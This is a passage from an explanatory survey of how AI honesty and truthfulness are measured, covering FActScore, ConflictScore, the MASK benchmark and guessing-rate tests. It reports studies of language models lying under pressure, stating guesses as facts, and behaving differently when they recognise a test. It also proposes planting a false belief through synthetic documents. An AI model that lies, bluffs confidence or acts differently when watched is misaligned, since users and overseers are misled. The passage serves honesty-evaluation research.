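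The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels follow one idea. Labelling everything "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so the second part penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a sum as correct. α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds or changes one label at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that doesn't. Finally, the researchers finetune the model on the labels it has produced.

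On TruthfulQA and a set of mathematics problems, this method worked as well as finetuning on the correct labels. It also worked on a task that people do poorly, telling which of two blog posts a man had written, where it was 80% accurate and human annotators were 60% accurate. The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because "what people commonly believe" is also a coherent idea, and the search could have found that instead of the truth. But the benchmark had been public for years, so its answers may have been in the Llama model's pretraining data.

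The method finds whichever idea is most prominent to the model, which may not be the one the researchers want. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing about poetry in general would lead a model to that rule.

Methods for finding what a model believes can also pick up a more prominent idea instead of truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a method related to Wen's that needs less compute, along with CCS, other probes, and probes trained on easy questions. One test used true and false political statements whose truth was unrelated to whether they were left-wing or right-wing. Even when the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, nearly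 every method sorted them mainly by political leaning. In another test, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, whereas changing the tense of a solution usually lowered it by less than 2.

Most methods were also about as confident when judging political opinions, which have no correct answer, as when judging mathematics. Combining several probes or adding some labelled easy questions helped only in some cases. The political and mathematical tests of misleading features used a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters, which had to judge each statement without reasoning first, so stronger models may do better.

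A popular misconception could mislead these methods in the same way as a political leaning, since both are useful for a model to track. The researchers had the correct labels, so they could see that the methods had sorted statements by political leaning. Canavan and colleagues warn that someone using such a method on questions nobody can answer would have no labels to check against and might not notice if it failed.

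## Does agreement with text show that a model is honest?

Determining what a model believes is difficult, so researchers often check its answers against an encyclopedia or search results. This catches many false statements, but it is a poor test of honesty. The reference may contain the same mistake as the answer, and a model can give a correct answer that conflicts with what it believes.

### Three comparisons

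We can compare an answer with a reference text, with the world, or with the model's own belief. An answer is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches the model's belief. A match with the reference text shows only that somebody wrote the same thing. The table lists invented cases in which the three comparisons give different results.

| What the model does | Matches the reference | True | Matches its belief |
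|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds, as a popular website does, and believes it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says that bacteria cause cholera, but plans as though bad air does | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says that humans have more than five senses, and believes it, when the reference lists five | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repeats the goldfish claim to please a user, having worked out that it is false | Yes | No | No |

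The model that sincerely repeats the goldfish claim is honest but wrong. Checking its answer against a more accurate reference would reveal the mistake, but would not show whether the model believes the claim or repeats it to please a user.

The cholera case could arise if developers trained a model on old medical books and then rewarded it for giving the modern answer whenever someone asks about cholera. Suppose the model still advises a town to clear the smell from its streets and ignore its wells. It would then be reciting a correct consensus that it has not accepted, and it would get full marks on a test of accuracy. The working definition of belief fits awkwardly here, because the model asserts one claim and reasons from another. But its advice is probably better evidence of what it believes than an answer that training directly rewarded.

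### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer is not very informative. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, describe a method that checks each claim separately:

1. Ask a model for a biography of a named person.
2. Split the biography into short statements that each contain one piece of information. "She was born in Leeds in 1950" becomes two claims, one about the place and one about the year.
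3. Look for each claim in Wikipedia and mark it as supported or not.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

A model's score is the average over all the biographies it agrees to write. When people checked biographies of 183 people by hand, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search tool Perplexity 71.5%. These scores are long out of date. The researchers also automated the check, using a program that finds relevant Wikipedia passages and a language model that judges each claim against them. For each model, the best automated version came within 2 percentage points of the score from checking by hand, though the best version differed between models.

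A supported claim is one that the reference contains, which is different from a true one. We can write the relationship as:

score = t × c + (1 − t) × e

Here t is the share of the answer's claims that are true, c is the share of those true claims that appear in the reference, and e is the share of the false claims that appear in the reference. The numbers below are invented.

| Answer | t | c | e | Score |
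|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a famous person | 90% | 95% | 2% | 86% |
| About an obscure person | 90% | 60% | 2% | 54% |
| Copied from a reference that is 5% wrong | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The answers about the famous and the obscure person are equally accurate, but the obscure person's page leaves more out. Reporting bias therefore affects the marking as well as the training data. Min and colleagues found a case when they examined 30 Perplexity claims that had been marked unsupported. Annotators had wrongly marked the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, because Wikipedia states this only on the newspaper's page. Three of the 30 were annotation errors, typically of this kind. Another seven could be judged only by reading the whole page, often because it omitted something it should have mentioned if the claim were true.

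ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people were mentioned less often in text. Much of that fall is surely real, since models learn less about things that few documents mention. Sparse reference pages could account for some of it, but we can't tell how much from the published scores.

Omissions from the answer affect the score in the opposite direction. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. Its claims can all be correct and still mislead the reader. The method doesn't penalise such gaps, or a model that declines to write biographies of difficult subjects.

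Errors that a model shares with its reference text are harder to detect. One of the 30 claims repeated a sentence in Wikipedia that said a film had won its director several awards, although a table in Wikipedia correctly listed only one. The annotators happened to catch this error, but the researchers drew their sample only from unsupported claims, so it can't show how often a mistake in Wikipedia made a false claim look supported. This is a serious gap because language models train on Wikipedia, and if a model has memorised a page, its agreement with that page is not independent evidence that a claim is true.

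The same problem arises with multiple references. Suppose three websites each get dates wrong 10% of the time. If they research the dates independently, all three are wrong only 0.1% of the time. If two of them copy the third, all three are wrong 10% of the time, and an answer that matches them all looks far better confirmed than it is.

Citations don't solve this either. In Perplexity's biographies, 36.0% of the supported sentences had citations, compared with 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

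### Why references are still useful

Min and colleagues argue that we should judge a statement against a source its readers trust, partly because sources often conflict. They did not claim to measure truth in general. People can also judge fairly consistently whether Wikipedia supports a claim. Two annotators checking the same biographies agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the model.

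People also check a good reference more carefully than an ordinary corpus. Encyclopedia editors ask for evidence and correct mistakes, which removes many of the myths that survive on the wider web. The official figures for road and air crashes are text too, and they are far more reliable than a count of how often phrases appear. We can check many facts, such as the birth date of someone long dead, only through records of this kind.

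Checking claims without a reference can be much less accurate. When Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge the claims in its own biographies from memory, its judgments gave the biographies a score of 90.1%, compared with 58.3% from human checkers. When the prompt included passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's estimate fell to 65.1%. The human checkers also relied on Wikipedia, so the comparison can't reveal Wikipedia's errors, but ChatGPT probably invented most of the claims it wrongly accepted.

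A mismatch with a carefully chosen reference is good evidence that a model's claim is false. To conclude that the model was dishonest, we would also need to know that it believed something else.

### When the sources disagree

FActScore assumes that the reference doesn't contradict itself, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps that assumption. It is reasonable for biographies in a single encyclopedia but not for a page of search results. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, compare each claim with each document separately and calculate two numbers:

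contested share = claims with both supporting and contradicting documents / all claims

severity = average over claims of [contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)]

In one of their examples, an answer contains six claims, each supported by at least one document. A method that treats the documents as a single source would give the answer a perfect score. But other documents contradict four of the claims, so the contested share is 67%, and the severity is 0.38. Perplexity made this kind of mistake in September 2025. When the researchers asked whether everyone should get vaccinated, it strongly recommended that everyone should, without mentioning the medical exceptions that some of its sources described.

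The researchers then gave three models conflicting web pages on each of 100 topics and asked for a three-paragraph report. The table shows the contested share, in percent, for prompts with no advice about conflicts, a brief request for caution, and detailed rules for handling disagreement.

| Model | No advice | Brief advice | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
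| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9 | 52.0 | 55.8 |

About half of the claims took one side of a dispute, whatever the instructions. Some of this may come from the scoring, because a balanced report can give one source's view and then another's, and the program may count each view as a separate contested claim. Liu and colleagues suggest this as one reason the detailed rules sometimes made the score worse.

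ConflictScore also gives every document equal weight. The researchers had models answer TruthfulQA questions using search results, then told them about any conflicts and let them answer again. Accuracy rose for all four models, from 84.9% to 89.0% in the best case, although asking that model to use the evidence carefully was enough to reach 86.8%. One model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, but not chewing it. On its second attempt, it noted that several authoritative-looking pages said chewing was illegal, and switched to the wrong answer. If those pages had copied each other, counting them separately would have made a single mistake look like a consensus.

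Reference labels can be wrong as well. The researchers examined 50 cases in which their program disagreed with the human-made labels in datasets, and judged the label wrong in 28 of them. Some of the labels were out of date.

Other recent work tries to preserve disagreement between sources. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) proposes a system that converts unresolved conflicts between retrieved passages into uncertainty about the answer. *ConflictRAG* (2026) proposes a score that gives 35% of its weight to correctness and the rest to detecting conflicts, resolving them sensibly and representing the sources faithfully. By design, the score favours systems with a component for handling conflicts, so it is more useful for diagnosing problems than for ranking systems.

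A model that ignores a conflict between documents isn't necessarily dishonest. It may have missed the conflict, or have good reasons to trust one side. It would be dishonest if it treated the question as open in its own reasoning but told the user it was settled. Comparing its answer with the documents isn't enough to show that.

### Measuring the belief before applying pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, directly compare a model's statements with its beliefs. They argue that developers often present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty, so a model seems more honest only because it knows more. In their terms, a model is inaccurate when its belief is false, and it lies when it makes a statement it does not believe so that someone else will believe it.

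MASK has 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has three steps:

1. Give the model a prompt that creates a reason to lie. It might ask for a press statement or a grant proposal in which a false claim would be useful.
2. Ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, without the pressure. For yes-or-no facts, also ask two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, record that the model has no belief.
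3. Have another language model work out what each response claims about the fact. Compare the statement under pressure with the belief to measure lying, and compare the belief with the correct answer to measure accuracy.

The researchers tested 30 models. Among ten well-known ones, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. No model in their main comparison was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time, because many responses avoided the question. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures are not estimates for current models.

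Two checks suggest that MASK measures roughly what it should. Human labels matched its automated verdicts in 86.4% of 150 cases. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside the original scenario, whether its earlier response had been honest, its answer matched MASK's verdict 83.6% of the time. MASK doesn't separately test whether a model intends to deceive, but the researchers wrote scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, and left out obvious fiction.

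Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between training compute and score was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of lies, so a model can't lose points on a fact it has no consistent belief about. Larger models gave consistent answers more often, so they had more chances to lie. This could explain part of the negative correlation, but it would not explain why so much extra knowledge brought no visible gain in honesty.

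A simple instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 points. Because the instruction contained no new facts, these gains are further evidence that knowledge and honesty are separate.

MASK's main weakness is that a model's neutral answer may not be its belief. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that some of the examples concern facts widely documented in pretraining text. A model could answer these consistently by reciting what people usually write. Asking three times would not reveal this, because a model can repeat a well-learned phrase as consistently as it states a belief. The indirect questions are a better check, but they cover only yes-or-no facts, and a model could also answer them from familiar text.

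If one of the censored Chinese models gave the same false answer about the Tiananmen Square protests every time, MASK would record that answer as the model's belief, even if the model had learned the facts. MASK would then count repeating the answer under pressure as honesty.

### Guessing is different from lying

If a model has no belief about when a bridge opened, any year it gives is a guess and can't contradict a belief, so MASK would not count the answer as a lie. The user may still be misled, because "It opened in 1874" looks the same whether the model learned the date or made it up.

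Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of how often models guess. It asks specialist questions, drawn from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and engineering, and the models can't search for the answers. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, and that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. The test's "hallucination rate", which we can call the guessing rate, is:

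guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions left unanswered)

The rate therefore covers only the questions that a model didn't get fully right. The original test had 6,000 questions. The current version has 3,000, all private, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a methodology page from Artificial Analysis, which runs the test.

In November 2026, the guessing rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The table shows three other models from an October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The overall index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the unstated figures can be calculated.

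| Model | Guessing rate | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% | about 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% | about 50% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers, but also almost four times as many wrong ones as Gemini 4 Carbon. It would rank first on an ordinary test, which counts only correct answers. Such tests reward guessing, because a model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average if it guesses and nothing if it declines to answer. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the model should answer only when it is more likely than not to be right. Jackson and colleagues, like Kalai and colleagues before them, think that tests without a penalty for wrong answers have encouraged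 developers to train models that guess.

Guessing can fall quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. But a low rate doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. On one of the company's leaderboards, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

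Rates from different tests aren't comparable, even when they have the same name. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026).

The guessing rate also includes sincere mistakes. A model that has firmly learned a common error will answer confidently but wrongly, and the formula will count this as a guess. Asking the same question several times could help separate the two, since invented dates often vary between answers and a learned error usually doesn't. This test would be imperfect, because some models may always give the same guess.

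Whether a guess is dishonest depends on what the model conveys about its confidence. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable, so a best guess counts as honest. But a model that gives 1874 a probability of 20% and states it as a fact has misrepresented how sure it is. Saying that 1874 is a guess would be more honest.

### What an honesty test must measure

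An honesty test needs evidence of belief beyond the model's answers to direct questions. Slocum and colleagues' three tests of belief depth are a good start, although the truth probes in one of them have weaknesses. Researchers can also check that an answer survives changes that shouldn't matter. A test from Artificial Analysis moves or rewords the options, or negates the question, and checks whether the model's decision still holds. This stability is necessary for a belief, but a memorised error can also be stable.

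The test should also compare the model's stated confidence with the confidence its other answers or bets suggest, and look for misleading omissions, which MASK excludes by design. One way to test for omissions would be to give a model a document with an inconvenient fact, confirm that it can use the fact when asked, and then see whether it mentions the fact to someone who needs it.

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that in 43% of transcripts from its automated behaviour audits, the model's internal states showed it treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how this changed the model's behaviour. The audits did not specifically test honesty,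 but a model could easily recognise that it is being tested when a scenario openly tempts it to lie.

Cases where a model's belief conflicts with the text would be the most informative. Researchers could use synthetic documents to teach a model a false but plausible claim, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and confirm that the model relies on it in unrelated tasks. They could then ask the model to write a museum label for an employer who wants the standard account. If the model presented that account as its own view, it would fail the honesty test, even though every claim would be true and match the reference. It would pass if it explained that the standard account differs from what it believes, even though its belief is wrong.
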